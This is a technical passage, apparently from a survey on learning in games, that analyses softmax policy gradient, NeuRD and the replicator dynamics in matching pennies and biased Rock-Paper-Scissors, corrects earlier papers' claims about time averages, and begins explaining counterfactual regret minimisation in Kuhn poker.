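NeuRD is also a form of natural policy gradient, a method that Kakade introduced in the early 2000s. A natural gradient measures the size of a step by how much the probabilities change, rather than by how far the parameters move. It is computed by multiplying the ordinary gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix F, which for a softmax has the entries xₐ(1 − xₐ) on the diagonal and −xₐx_b elsewhere. These are the derivatives of the softmax above, so the ordinary gradient is F times the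 vector of payoffs, and multiplying by the inverse of F leaves the payoffs themselves, which is the NeuRD update. Strictly, F has no inverse, because it sends a vector of equal payoffs to zero. But the ambiguity amounts to a constant added to every logit, which doesn't change the probabilities.

In a neural network, Hennes and colleagues apply this correction only to the softmax and use the ordinary gradient for the layers below it. The full natural gradient would require inverting a matrix with a row for every network parameter.

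### With two actions the average still converges

Slowness alone does not stop the time average from reaching equilibrium. With two actions, let x be the probability of the first. Its advantage is (1 − x)(u₁ − u₂), so its logit rises at the rate x(1 − x)(u₁ − u₂), and the other logit falls at the same rate. Together they give

dx/dt = 2x²(1 − x)²·(u₁ − u₂).

*The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) derives the same equation, multiplied by a learning rate, for agents who choose between cooperating and defecting.

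The multiplier depends only on x, so a change of coordinate removes it. Define

g(x) = ln(x/(1 − x)) + ½[1/(1 − x) − 1/x].

The derivative of g is 1/(2x²(1 − x)²), so dg/dt = u₁ − u₂. Policy gradient with two actions therefore passes the payoff-rate test. Integrating as before shows that the difference between the two actions' payoffs against the opponent's average strategy equals [g(x(T)) − g(x(0))]/T, which goes to zero as T grows, as long as x stays away from 0 and 1.

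In a two-player zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium, a constant of motion keeps it away. Let the opponent play its first action with probability y, and let p and q be the two equilibrium probabilities. Player 1's payoff difference is then a multiple of y − q, and Player 2's is the opposite multiple of x − p. It follows that

∫ (x − p)/(2x²(1 − x)²) dx + ∫ (y − q)/(2y²(1 − y)²) dy

never changes. It has its minimum at the equilibrium and grows without limit towards the edges, so the paths are closed loops.

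Consider matching pennies where Player 1 wins when the coins match, two heads are worth 3 points, and every other result is worth 1 point. At equilibrium both players choose heads a third of the time. If both start from even odds, each player's probability of heads swings between about 0.17 and 0.57 forever. When Player 2 plays heads with probability y, heads earns 6y − 2 more than tails for Player 1. The error in Player 2's average probability of heads is therefore [g(x(T)) − g(x(0))]/(6T), which is at most 0.66/T on this loop. The same bound holds for Player 1, so by T = 100 both averages are within 0.007 of one third.

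Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras (2019), in *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent*, studied gradient play in two-action zero-sum games where each player's probability can be any smooth function of that player's parameters. Softmax is one such function. The motion always reduces to the two players' probabilities, each with its own speed multiplier. Flokas et al. prove that play is typically periodic when the equilibrium is interior, and that time averages can recover the equilibrium.

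With three actions this argument breaks down. A substitution by Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, makes the reason visible. They replace each logit by its reciprocal weight rₐ = exp(−θₐ), which moves at the rate

ṙₐ = −(uₐ − ū)/Z, where Z = Σ_b exp(θ_b).

The difference r_b − rₐ changes at the rate (uₐ − u_b)/Z, which is the payoff rate divided by Z, and Z varies as the strategy moves. Policy gradient never changes the sum of the logits, so with two actions a single number determines both the strategy and Z. This is why the rescaling above can absorb Z. With three actions, it takes two numbers to determine Z, and r_b − rₐ is only one of them, so no rescaling of the difference can remove Z. No other set of coordinates passes the payoff-rate test either, so the plain average of policy gradient loses its guarantee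 once there are three actions.

### Heads for a while, then tails

A third action can do harm even when nobody would want to play it. Hennes and colleagues show this with ordinary matching pennies, played for one point a round, where the learner wins when the coins match. The opponent follows a fixed schedule, playing heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. After each round, the learner sees what each of its actions would have earned. Over T rounds, always playing heads earns −0.2T and always playing tails earns 0.2T, so regret is measured against always playing tails.

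Hedge's regret stayed constant however long the game lasted. Policy gradient's regret grew roughly like √T, even with the step size tuned separately for each T. When the learner also had a third action that forfeits the round and always earns −1, policy gradient's regret grew in proportion to T, while Hedge's remained constant.

In the two-action game, Hedge does not adapt to the change sooner than softmax policy gradient does. The gap between Hedge's logits for heads and tails grows by 2η per round during the heads phase and shrinks by 2η per round during the tails phase. After 0.4T rounds of heads, Hedge therefore needs 0.4T rounds of tails before it switches, and its losses in those rounds cancel its earlier winnings. It then wins for the last 0.2T rounds, which gives it the same total as always playing tails.

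Policy gradient with two actions behaves similarly. Near the heads corner, the lead grows at 4η times the small probability of tails, and in the tails phase it shrinks at the same speed. The changeover again comes after about 0.8T rounds. What policy gradient loses is the slow finish, since the probability of heads dwindles like 1/t where Hedge's shrinks exponentially. (In continuous time with a fixed step this adds a regret of order ln T, so the square root is probably best read as a description of the runs that Hennes and colleagues made.)

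The forfeit action makes the way back longer than the way out. Suppose the learner is near the heads corner, and tails and forfeit each have a small probability ε. While the opponent plays heads, the logits move at these rates, in multiples of ηε:

| | Heads | Tails | Forfeit | Lead of heads over tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Opponent plays heads** | +4 | −2 | −2 | +6 |
| **Opponent switches to tails** | −2 | +2 | about 0 | −4 |

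In the first phase, heads gains from being better than two other actions. After the switch, its advantage is only slightly negative, because the learner plays heads nearly all the time and so the average payoff is close to what heads earns. Tails has a large advantage, but the update multiplies it by a tiny probability. Forfeit hardly moves, since its probability and its disadvantage are tiny. The lead therefore closes at two thirds of the speed at which it opened, so closing it takes one and a half times as long.

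The way back takes one and a half times 0.4T, or 0.6T, which is the whole tails phase. In a long game, policy gradient therefore reaches the changeover just as the game ends. By then it has won about 0.4T and lost about 0.6T, while always playing tails would have earned 0.2T, so its regret approaches 0.4T. Each further useless action would lengthen the way back by another 0.2T.

Hennes and colleagues plotted the logits for a 100-round game with the forfeit action, using the best step size for policy gradient, η = 0.21. After the switch, the forfeit logit was almost flat under policy gradient but kept falling under Hedge, because Hedge applies the full payoff of −1 to that logit in every round, whatever the action's probability.

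The experiment has a limited scope because the opponent follows a fixed script, and policy gradient would recover if the tails phase were a little longer. But a learning opponent in a cyclic game also repeatedly changes what it plays, and each change favours an action that the learner has been neglecting.

### Rock-Paper-Scissors with changing payoffs

The second test ran NeuRD and policy gradient on biased Rock-Paper-Scissors and changed the bias during play. The win for rock over scissors, ν, was 20 for the first 1,000 iterations, 0 for the next 1,000 and 20 again for the last 1,000. Hennes and colleagues did not reset the strategies between phases. They ran 100 trials from random starting points in the triangle and measured the NashConv of the average strategy against the equilibrium of the current phase. NeuRD's NashConv fell in every phase, while policy gradient's levelled off.

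With ν = 20, the equilibrium is (0.05, 0.91, 0.05), close to the paper corner. Hennes and colleagues say the middle phase moves the equilibrium to the centre. In their printed payoff table, it is at the centre when ν = 1 but not when ν = 0, so it's unclear which of the two games they ran. Both rules faced the same payoffs, so the comparison between them is still valid.

A more serious problem is that the plateau may not reflect a lasting error in policy gradient, because each phase is so short. One iteration covers 0.1 units of time, so a phase lasts 100 units. On the printed payoffs with ν = 20, a small lap around the equilibrium takes the replicator about 6.6 units. Policy gradient's laps are longer by a factor of 1/√(3p₁p₂p₃), which is 13 here, so each takes about 88 units. The replicator therefore completes about fifteen laps per phase and policy gradient about one. An average over a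 single lap, much of it left over from a poor starting point, would be far from equilibrium even if policy gradient had no lasting error. The test clearly shows that policy gradient adapts slowly, but a longer run with fixed payoffs is needed to tell whether its average would ever reach equilibrium.

### Good and bad starting points

Even when the opponent's strategy is fixed, the factor can initially move the learner in the wrong direction. *On the Evolutionary Dynamics of Soft-Max Policy Gradient in Multi-Agent Games*, by Bernasconi, Cacciamani and colleagues, works out exactly when this happens. It treats policy gradient as the replicator dynamics of a different game, in which action a earns xₐ(uₐ − ū) instead of uₐ. These new payoffs are not linear in the probabilities, so the replicator's theorems do not automatically apply.

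Suppose one action is the unique best reply to the fixed opponent. Policy gradient always converges to it, and the learner's expected payoff rises steadily. The shortfall from the best reply's payoff shrinks like 1/t under policy gradient, but exponentially under the replicator dynamics. With two actions, a payoff gap of 1 and equal starting probabilities, policy gradient still plays the worse action with probability 0.005 after 100 units of time.

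Under the replicator, the best action's probability always grows relative to every other action's. Under policy gradient, it grows relative to action k's only if the best action's probability times its advantage is larger than the same product for k. A common, fairly good action can therefore gain probability relative to a rare, better one. Bernasconi and colleagues call a starting point bad if some action initially gains probability relative to the best one.

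Their example is ordinary Rock-Paper-Scissors against an opponent who plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities (0.05, 0.90, 0.05). Rock earns −0.85, paper 0 and scissors 0.85. A learner who starts from (0.60, 0.35, 0.05) has an average payoff of about −0.47, so paper has an advantage of 0.47 and scissors an advantage of 1.32. Softmax policy gradient multiplies each advantage by the learner's probability of playing that action, which gives 0.16 for paper and 0.07 for scissors, so paper's logit rises more than twice as fast.

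In a numerical solution from this start, the probability of paper climbs to about 0.80 after 11 units of time, and scissors overtakes it only after about 20. Under the replicator, paper also rises for a while, to 0.50, because both rules shift probability away from rock. But scissors starts gaining on paper immediately and overtakes it after 2.3 units.

Bernasconi and colleagues describe the bad region using straight lines from the best reply's corner to every point on the opposite edge. On each line, all points beyond a certain distance from the corner are bad. In the example, if rock and paper are equally likely, the start is bad when scissors has a probability below 1/9, and the threshold is lower for any other split between them. Starting with a probability of one third on each action is always good, whatever the opponent plays, because equal probabilities cannot change the order of the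 advantages. With two actions the bad region is empty, since the only action besides the best reply has a negative advantage.

An opponent can exploit this. Bernasconi and colleagues prove that in a zero-sum game with a unique interior equilibrium, any learner strategy except the uniform one is a bad starting point against some fixed opponent strategy, which the opponent can find by linear programming. This strategy makes the learner's rarest action the best reply, but only by a small margin over some more common action. The two actions then have nearly equal advantages, so their probabilities determine which logit grows faster.

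In biased Rock-Paper-Scissors with ν = 3, the best reply's logit can grow more slowly than another action's even when the learner plays the equilibrium strategy (0.2, 0.6, 0.2). Against an opponent who plays (0.19, 0.71, 0.10), rock earns −0.41, paper 0.09 and scissors 0.14, and the learner's average payoff is 0. Scissors is the best reply, but its logit grows at 0.2 × 0.14 = 0.028, while paper's grows at 0.6 × 0.09 = 0.054.

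The 2025 journal version describes this as a way for an adversary to slow down a learner and exploit it. The theorem supports the slowdown more firmly than the exploitation. While the opponent holds its strategy fixed, the learner's payoff only rises. In the example it rises from 0, the value of the game, so the opponent loses points for as long as it slows the learner down. To profit, the opponent would have to wait until the learner has drifted towards paper and then switch to scissors, much as the scripted opponent in matching pennies switched to tails.

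Policy gradient favours common actions even among equally good ones. Suppose two actions tie for best and the learner starts out playing one more often than the other. The replicator keeps their ratio constant. Barzdukas and colleagues, who use policy gradient weights as a simple model of how training selects among behaviours in a language model, prove that under policy gradient the ratio keeps growing in favour of the more common action. Their reciprocal weights show that the less common action eventually disappears. The difference r_b − rₐ between two equally good actions never changes, while the reciprocal weight of every worse action grows without limit. The sum of the logits is constant, so the product of all the reciprocal weights is too. The reciprocal weight of the more common action must then go to zero while the other's does not, so the probability of the less common action goes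 to zero.

### What the factor leaves alone

Inside the triangle, where every action has positive probability, both rules stop exactly where all advantages are zero, which is also the condition for an interior equilibrium. An equilibrium is evolutionarily stable if it earns more against any nearby mixture than that mixture earns against itself. Such an equilibrium attracts both the replicator and policy gradient. For example, in ordinary Rock-Paper-Scissors with wins made larger than losses, both rules spiral in to playing each action one third of the time.

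Bernasconi and colleagues prove that the joint motion of two separate policy gradient learners preserves a volume, as that of two replicator learners does, so no interior equilibrium can attract them. They also argue that the motion is chaotic, based on a simulation of ordinary Rock-Paper-Scissors with a step of 0.1. They drew ten starting strategies from a small region around (1/6, 1/3, 1/2), followed each for 10,000 steps, and repeated the procedure 50 times. The largest distance between the ten strategies grew to about √2, the distance between two corners of the triangle.

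Finite steps may explain that result more simply, since they push policy gradient outwards just as they push Hedge. Near the centre, a step size of 0.1 multiplies the distance from equilibrium by about six over 10,000 steps, enough to carry these starting points to the edge. Strategies that started close together but circle slightly out of phase would then be near different corners, even if the continuous equation is not chaotic.

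## Biased Rock-Paper-Scissors: why the policy-gradient average misses the equilibrium

The test with changing payoffs was too short to show whether the average of softmax policy gradient ever settles at the equilibrium. Hennes and colleagues also studied the biased game with fixed payoffs, and for ν = 3 they plotted the path of the time average in the triangle. The path reached the equilibrium at (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) under the replicator dynamics but not under softmax policy gradient.

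They then measured the NashConv of the time-averaged strategy in the biased game, starting from 100 strategies drawn uniformly from the triangle. They integrated the continuous equations numerically with a time step of 0.1, so NeuRD and the replicator dynamics are the same rule in this test. NeuRD's NashConv kept falling, while policy gradient's fell more slowly and then levelled off.

Their explanation is that the extra probability factor slows learning, most of all near the corners, and they plot the ratio of the two rules' speeds across the triangle. The replicator moves three times as fast as policy gradient at equal thirds and twelve times as fast at (0.08, 0.84, 0.08). But slowness alone cannot explain why the average misses the equilibrium, because a rule that followed the replicator's path at a tenth of its speed everywhere would have the same average after each lap. The average can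 only go wrong if the slowing is uneven along the loop, and the plots alone do not show how that produces a lasting error.

Other papers on self-play mostly focus on the current strategy. *EMAgnet* (2026), on self-play training in large games, warns that plain policy gradient can cycle or diverge. Savcı calls it a classical fact that the time average of self-play gradient ascent converges even though the strategy cycles. That is true for gradient ascent on the probabilities themselves, but it does not carry over to gradient ascent on the logits, which is how programs usually learn.

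### Plots that point the other way

The earlier paper *Actor-Critic Policy Optimization in Partially Observable Multiagent Environments* (Srinivasan, Lanctot and colleagues, 2018) seems to contradict the finding, and four of its authors later worked on NeuRD. It introduced regret policy gradient (RPG), which treats each action's advantage as a regret and changes the logits to reduce the sum of the positive regrets. The gradient of that sum is the ordinary policy gradient multiplied by n, the number of actions whose advantage is not negative, so RPG follows the same paths as softmax policy gradient at a different speed.

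Srinivasan and colleagues plotted the time average of RPG in matching pennies, ordinary Rock-Paper-Scissors, a biased version and a "generalised" version. They saw it converge to the equilibrium in all four, and concluded that RPG minimises regret in these games.

Three of the four games could not have shown a failure:

- In matching pennies, one action always has a positive advantage and the other a negative one, so n = 1 and RPG is softmax policy gradient. With two actions its average does converge.
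- In ordinary Rock-Paper-Scissors, the rule treats the three actions alike, so symmetry puts the average at the centre.
- The generalised game pays 2 for a win, 1 for a tie and 0 for a loss. It is the ordinary game with 1 added to every payoff, which leaves all advantages unchanged.

In the remaining game, biased Rock-Paper-Scissors, rock beats scissors by 0.5, paper beats rock by 0.25 and scissors beats paper by 0.05. The equilibrium is (1/16, 5/8, 5/16), the same as in the α-Rank paper's version. The evidence for convergence in this game is a plot of the averaged paths, and such a plot can hide a small error. We can calculate how small the error should be.

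### A weighted average that does converge

Take a symmetric zero-sum game with a unique interior equilibrium p, and let a single strategy x play against itself. The average payoff is zero, so policy gradient moves each logit at the rate

θ̇ₐ = xₐ(Ax)ₐ.

The sum of the logits never changes, and we can take it to be zero. The product of all the probabilities is then 1/Zᵐ, where m is the number of actions and Z = Σ exp(θ_b). This makes 1/Z the geometric mean of the probabilities,

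g = (x₁x₂x₃)^(1/3) with three actions.

The reciprocal weights rₐ = exp(−θₐ) then equal g/xₐ, and they change at the rate

ṙₐ = −rₐxₐ(Ax)ₐ = −g·(Ax)ₐ.

The factor g is the same for all actions but varies over time, which is why the rule fails the payoff-rate test.

The equation has a constant of motion. Multiply each rₐ by pₐ and add them up:

Q = Σ pₐrₐ.

Q changes at the rate −g p·Ax, which is zero because p has zero payoff against every strategy. Q therefore stays constant and plays the same role as K in the replicator dynamics. No rₐ can exceed Q/pₐ, and since the product of all the rₐ is 1, none can approach zero. Every logit therefore stays bounded, and every probability stays above a positive constant. With three actions, the paths are closed loops around p.

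Integrating the same equation from 0 to T gives

rₐ(0) − rₐ(T) = ∫₀ᵀ g·(Ax)ₐ dt = (A ∫₀ᵀ g x dt)ₐ.

The left side is bounded. Divide both sides by ∫ g dt, which grows at least in proportion to T, and the left side goes to zero. Every action then earns nearly nothing against the weighted average

x̃(T) = ∫₀ᵀ g x dt / ∫₀ᵀ g dt,

so x̃ converges to p. Softmax policy gradient does have an average that finds the equilibrium, but each moment counts in proportion to g.

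The plain average counts every moment equally. The mean of a product is the product of the means plus the covariance, so over whole laps

x̄ₐ = pₐ − cov(g, xₐ)/ḡ,

where ḡ is the mean of g. The plain average equals p only if g is uncorrelated with the probability of every action. The replicator's equation has no factor g, so it has no such error.

The geometric mean g is largest at equal thirds and falls towards zero at the edges of the triangle. Payoffs move the reciprocal weights slowly where g is small, so the learner spends more time near lopsided strategies. When the equilibrium is lopsided, the most lopsided points on the loop around it lie on one side, so the plain average shifts toward that side.

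### The biased game from equal thirds

For ν = 3 and a start at equal thirds, all logits begin at zero and Q = 1. The equation of the loop is

g·(0.2/x₁ + 0.6/x₂ + 0.2/x₃) = 1.

Integrating along this loop gives the numbers in the table. The replicator's loop from the same start is there for comparison.

| | Replicator | Softmax policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| **Range of rock and of scissors** | 0.05 to 0.46 | 0.07 to 0.47 |
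| **Range of paper** | 0.33 to 0.83 | 0.33 to 0.84 |
| **Time for one lap** | 9.2 | 41 |
| **Share of the lap with paper above 0.6** | 52% | 62% |
| **Average over a lap** | (0.20, 0.60, 0.20) | (0.18, 0.64, 0.18) |
| **NashConv of that average** | 0 | 0.20 |

The two loops nearly coincide, so the difference between their time averages comes from timing. Under policy gradient, g is 0.33 at equal thirds and 0.18 when paper peaks. Its mean over the lap is 0.237, and its covariance with paper's probability is −0.0096. Dividing the size of the covariance by the mean gives the error of 0.04 in paper's share.

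Against the average strategy, scissors earns 0.64 − 3 × 0.18, or about 0.10 a round. More laps do not help, because each one repeats the error. The average's NashConv stops improving at 0.20, which is consistent with the levelling-off in the experiment. This is still much better than the 1.33 at the starting point of equal thirds.

The learner's regret also grows in proportion to T, even though the game is zero-sum and the payoffs never change. In self-play, the learner earns 0 on average in every round, while a player who always chose scissors against it would have averaged 0.10 per round.

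The calculation uses the continuous equations, so the numerical time step of 0.1 does not cause the failure. If Hennes and colleagues took simple straight-line steps, these would have made the failure slightly worse. Near the equilibrium, such steps double the size of policy gradient's loop about every 3,200 steps, and larger loops have larger errors.

### The size of the error

Near the equilibrium, the error follows a simple formula. Suppose the logits differ from their equilibrium values by small amounts δₐ that add up to zero, and let ρ be the length of this vector of differences. To first order, Q depends only on ρ, so ρ stays constant, and with three actions the logits move around a circle at a steady speed. Meanwhile log g changes by −Σ p_bδ_b, and xₐ changes by pₐ(δₐ − Σ p_bδ_b). Averaging the product of these two changes over the circle gives

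x̄ₐ − pₐ ≈ (ρ²/2)·pₐ·(pₐ − Σ_b p_b²).

An action gets too much weight in the average if its equilibrium probability is above Σ p_b², and too little if it is below. In ordinary Rock-Paper-Scissors, every pₐ and Σ p_b² equal 1/3, so the error is zero. For ν = 3, Σ p_b² is 0.44, so paper's average is too high by 0.048ρ² and rock's and scissors' are too low by 0.024ρ² each. The uniform policy is at distance ρ = 0.90, where the formula gives an error of 0.039 for paper, close to the exact 0.040.

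The error depends on the square of the distance from the equilibrium, so it shrinks quickly as that distance falls. On a loop where the probability of paper swings by 0.1 to either side of 0.6, its average is off by only about 0.006.

With three actions there is also an exact formula, for loops of any size. Put yₐ = pₐrₐ. The sum of the three y's is Q and their product is p₁p₂p₃, so both are constant, and both treat the three actions alike. The direction of motion does too. For ν = 3,

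ẏ₁ = 0.12·g²·(1/y₂ − 1/y₃),

and the equations for paper and scissors are the same with the labels rotated. The bias of the game enters only through the speed, because 1/g = p₁/y₁ + p₂/y₂ + p₃/y₃.

Imagine the same trip around the loop with the factor g² removed from the speed. On that trip the mean of 1/yₐ² is the same for every action, and the mean of 1/(yₐy_b) is the same for every pair. Let k be the first mean divided by the second, minus one. Putting g² back gives the plain average of softmax policy gradient:

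x̄ₐ = pₐ(1 + k pₐ) / (1 + k Σ_b p_b²).

The number k is zero at the equilibrium, about ρ²/2 on small loops, and larger on larger ones. This is what it gives for different starting points in the biased game with ν = 3:

| Start | k | Average over a lap | NashConv of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **(0.25, 0.5, 0.25)** | 0.06 | (0.197, 0.605, 0.197) | 0.03 |
| **Equal thirds** | 0.52 | (0.180, 0.640, 0.180) | 0.20 |
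| **(0.6, 0.2, 0.2)** | 1.8 | (0.152, 0.695, 0.152) | 0.48 |
| **Ever closer to the edge** | grows without limit | approaches (0.091, 0.818, 0.091) | approaches 1.09 |

The limit of the plain average therefore depends on where the learner started, unlike the replicator's. For each of the 100 random starts used by Hennes and colleagues, the average's NashConv has its own limit, which is zero only if the start is exactly at the equilibrium, so the mean NashConv over these starts must level off above zero.

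The formula also shows that a longer run would not have removed the error in the test with changing payoffs, which that test left open. For ν = 20 and a start at (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), k is about 13. The average over a lap is about (0.006, 0.988, 0.006), while the equilibrium is (0.045, 0.909, 0.045). The NashConv of that average is about 1.7.

### Back to the plots of 2018

RPG multiplies the speed of softmax policy gradient by 1 or 2, depending on how many actions currently have a positive advantage, but this does not correct the timing.

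Exchanging two of the y's, say those of paper and scissors, maps the loop onto itself and reverses the signs of all the payoffs. This pairs each point where one action has a positive advantage with a point where two do. RPG passes one of the two points at policy gradient's speed and the other at twice that speed, so it spends three quarters as much time on each pair as policy gradient does. The means that determine k take the same values at both points of a pair, so k is the same for both methods. In every symmetric zero-sum game with three actions and an interior equilibrium, RPG's average over a lap in self-play is therefore exactly the same as softmax policy gradient's.

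RPG should therefore have missed the equilibrium in the biased game of Srinivasan and colleagues. If it starts from equal thirds, its average should end at about (0.04, 0.70, 0.26), while the equilibrium is (0.06, 0.63, 0.31). A careful reader could see this gap in a triangle plot.

When play starts closer to the equilibrium, the gap between the average and the equilibrium is easy to overlook. On a loop where paper's share varies by 0.15 on either side of its equilibrium value, the average is off by only 0.01, about the width of a plotted dot. Learning is also slow because the payoffs are small. RPG takes about 280 units of time to complete a small loop, and the average must be plotted over many loops before its limit is clear.

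The observations in both papers can be correct if the paths plotted in 2018 started fairly near the equilibrium or did not run for long. The calculation nevertheless supports the later paper. The earlier conclusion that RPG minimises regret holds for matching pennies and the two symmetric versions of Rock-Paper-Scissors, but not for the biased game.

### Two separate learners

So far a single strategy has played against itself. Now let Player 1 use x and Player 2 use y, each with its own logits, and write g_x and g_y for the geometric means of their probabilities. Player 1's reciprocal weights change at the rate

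ṙₐ = −g_x·[(Ay)ₐ − x·Ay].

The term x·Ay cancels when we compare two actions. If we integrate as before and all the reciprocal weights stay bounded, then in the limit all of Player 1's actions earn the same payoff against the average of y weighted by g_x, Player 1's geometric mean. To recover the equilibrium from two such learners, we therefore have to average each player's strategies using the other player's g as weights.

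The plain average of Player 2's strategy differs from the equilibrium by −cov(g_x, y)/ḡ_x. In self-play the two strategies are identical, so this is the earlier formula. With separate learners, the error depends on how the two players' movements are related.

Near the equilibrium of a symmetric zero-sum game with three actions, the relation is easy to work out. Let δ and ε be the vectors by which the two players' logits initially differ from equilibrium. The sum of the two vectors rotates in one direction and their difference rotates in the other, at the same speed. Averaging over a lap gives an error in both players' plain averages of about

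½(δ·ε)·pₐ·(pₐ − Σ_b p_b²),

where δ·ε = Σ δₐεₐ. If the players start from the same strategy, this is the self-play formula. If their logits start out displaced in perpendicular directions, the error vanishes at this order. If they start on opposite sides of the equilibrium, the error changes sign, and for ν = 3 both averages contain too little paper.

If the average misses the equilibrium in self-play, we therefore can't infer much about the averages of two learners that start at different points. The approximation also holds for only a moderate number of laps, because it ignores slow changes in the size and shape of the loops.

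Whether the loops stay bounded at all is a harder problem. In self-play the constant Q keeps the strategy away from the edge. The natural candidate for two learners is the sum of a Q for each player, Σ pₐ exp(−θₐ) + Σ q_b exp(−φ_b), where q is Player 2's equilibrium strategy and φ are Player 2's logits. This sum changes at the rate

(g_x − g_y)·(x·Ay − v),

where v is the value of the game. The replicator dynamics have no g's, so there the corresponding terms cancel. Here they cancel when the two geometric means are equal, as in self-play, but generally not otherwise. Without some other constant to replace it, the argument above does not show that the reciprocal weights stay bounded, and then even the weighted averages have no guarantee.

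Two softmax policy gradient learners conserve a weighted volume in the space of both players' logits. Player 1's motion changes the volume of a small region of starting points at the relative rate −2Σ xₐ²(uₐ − ū), where uₐ = (Ay)ₐ and ū = x·Ay, and changes the factor 1/g_x² at the opposite relative rate. The same is true for Player 2, so the volume weighted by 1/(g_x²g_y²) stays constant.

Bernasconi and colleagues proved the conservation result in 2022, but with a different weight, one divided by the product of all the probabilities. That weight works for the replicator dynamics but not for softmax policy gradient, as one can check with two actions per player. For policy gradient, the proof needs the further factor 1/(g_x²g_y²). With that factor their theorem holds, so no closed set of strategies in the interior can attract all the play that starts near it.

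The theorem does not guarantee that play stays in the interior. The weighted volume near the edges is infinite, so a region of starting points could move towards the edge without violating conservation. The introduction to the 2022 paper describes the dynamics as Poincaré recurrent, but its discussion of the theorem is more careful and allows for either recurrence or convergence to the edge. Recurrence requires that play stay in a region of finite weighted volume, and the conservation law alone does not guarantee this.

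Bernasconi and colleagues' evidence for chaos is that ten nearby starting strategies spread apart, which could also come from finite steps. Flokas and colleagues proved that finite steps can make play diverge from the equilibrium when each player's probability is a sigmoid function, which is the softmax for two actions. The abstract of the 2025 journal version of Bernasconi and colleagues' paper describes evidence that the volume of the set of starting points expands over time, but also states that the dynamics preserve that volume. The 2022 experiment measured the set's diameter, which can grow while its volume stays the same.

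Chaos would not necessarily harm the averages, since those of two replicator learners converge even when play is chaotic.

For two softmax policy gradient learners with three or more actions, neither the conserved volume nor the simulations show whether the time averages reach the equilibrium. If chaotic play made one learner's g uncorrelated with the other's strategy, the covariance would vanish and the plain averages would reach it. If the two stayed correlated, as in self-play, the plain averages would miss it. The 2022 paper does not study time averages. Testing this would require long runs of the biased game with two separate learners and very small steps, recording both the plain and the weighted averages.

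## Carrying the replicator rule over to neural networks

In Rock-Paper-Scissors each player chooses once, but poker players choose several times in a hand without seeing all the cards. Both differences affect how to average strategies and which payoffs to use in the replicator rule.

### Strategies over information states

Kuhn poker is a small benchmark game played with three cards, a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts one chip in the pot, keeps one more and receives a card. Player 1 either bets the remaining chip or passes. If Player 1 passes, Player 2 may bet. When one player bets, the other must either call by adding a chip or fold. Unless someone folds, the higher card wins the pot.

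A player cannot distinguish situations that differ only in the opponent's card. An information state groups such situations, for example "I hold the jack, I passed and the opponent bet". Kuhn poker has 12 information states, six for each player. A strategy is now a table with one mixed strategy per information state. In larger games, a neural network replaces the table. It takes a description of the information state and outputs the logits, so it can also produce a strategy for states that did not occur in training.

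### Averaging strategies with several decisions

Suppose Player 1 holds the jack and has used two strategies equally often. One passes and then folds if the opponent bets. The other always bets, so its table entry for "I passed and the opponent bet" is never used and could be anything, say "call". Averaging the two tables entry by entry gives a player who passes half the time and then calls half of the opponent's bets. Calling with the jack always loses two chips, while folding loses one. Against an opponent who always bets after a pass, the averaged player makes this mistake in a quarter of the hands with a jack, although neither original strategy made it.

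The probability of passing and then calling is a product of two table entries, so averaging the entries fails for the same reason that the averaging proof fails with three players. Averaging the products works instead, because the expected payoff in a two-player game is linear in each player's products of action probabilities. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024) explain this representation, which game theorists call the sequence form, in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*.

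Dividing the average probability of "pass, then call" by the average probability of "pass" gives the right probability of calling. For any information state s and action a, the average strategy is

x̄(s, a) = Σ_t ρ_t(s)·x_t(s, a) / Σ_t ρ_t(s),

where ρ_t(s) is the player's own reach probability, the product of the probabilities with which strategy t makes the player's earlier choices on the way to s. In the example, the strategy that passes has weight 1 and the strategy that bets has weight 0, so the average always folds. In a less extreme case, one strategy passes with probability 0.9 and calls with probability 0.1, and the other passes with 0.1 and calls with 0.9. The correct average calls with probability 0.18, while averaging the entries gives 0.5.

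The weights do not include the opponent's choices or the deal, because against any given opponent these affect all of the player's past strategies equally. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) describes an equivalent method, which is to pick one past strategy at random before each game and play it to the end.

### Counterfactual regret minimisation

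Low regret still leads to equilibrium in these games, but measuring regret now means comparing the learner with every complete plan for the game. Each player has 64 such plans in Kuhn poker and more than 10¹⁴⁰ in Leduc poker, a slightly larger benchmark. Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), published by Zinkevich and colleagues in 2007, makes the problem manageable by placing a small no-regret learner at every information state.

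Each local learner receives counterfactual values as its payoffs. The counterfactual value of an action at s is the sum of its expected payoffs over all the hidden situations in s, each weighted by the probability that the opponent and the deal produce it. The weights leave out the player's own probability of reaching s, as if the player had played to get there.

Suppose Player 2 holds the queen and Player 1 has bet. Player 1 must hold the jack or the king, and each of these deals has probability 1/6. If Player 1 bets half of the jacks and all of the kings, calling is worth (1/6)(1/2)(2) − (1/6)(2) = −1/6, and folding is worth −(1/12 + 1/6) = −1/4. The learner at this information state therefore assigns calling an advantage of 1/12 over folding. If Player 1 bets only a third of the jacks, both actions are worth −2/9, so neither gains probability relative to the other.

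Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's regret for the whole game is at most the sum of the positive regrets at that player's information states. The reach-weighted average strategies therefore converge to equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games if every local learner has low regret. The original method plays each action in proportion to its accumulated positive regret, but any other no-regret rule can replace it.

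### The 2018 theorem and its correction

Srinivasan and colleagues showed that ordinary policy gradient uses the counterfactual value multiplied by ρ(s), rather than the counterfactual value alone, as the derivative of the expected payoff with respect to x(s, a). The factor ρ(s) appears because changing a decision that the player rarely faces hardly changes the payoff. But ρ(s) is another multiplier that varies with the current strategy, and a network with a softmax output adds its own probability factor.

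Their theorem concerns projected gradient ascent on the probabilities at every information state, with a step of 1/√t in round t. By Zinkevich's result from 2003, the local regret after T rounds is at most

√T + (√T − ½)·|A|·Δ²,

where |A| is the number of actions and Δ the range of payoffs. The original paper concluded that the regret for the whole game was at most this amount multiplied by |S|/ρ_min, where |S| is the number of the player's information states and ρ_min the smallest own reach probability during learning. Average regret would then go to zero, and the average strategies would converge.

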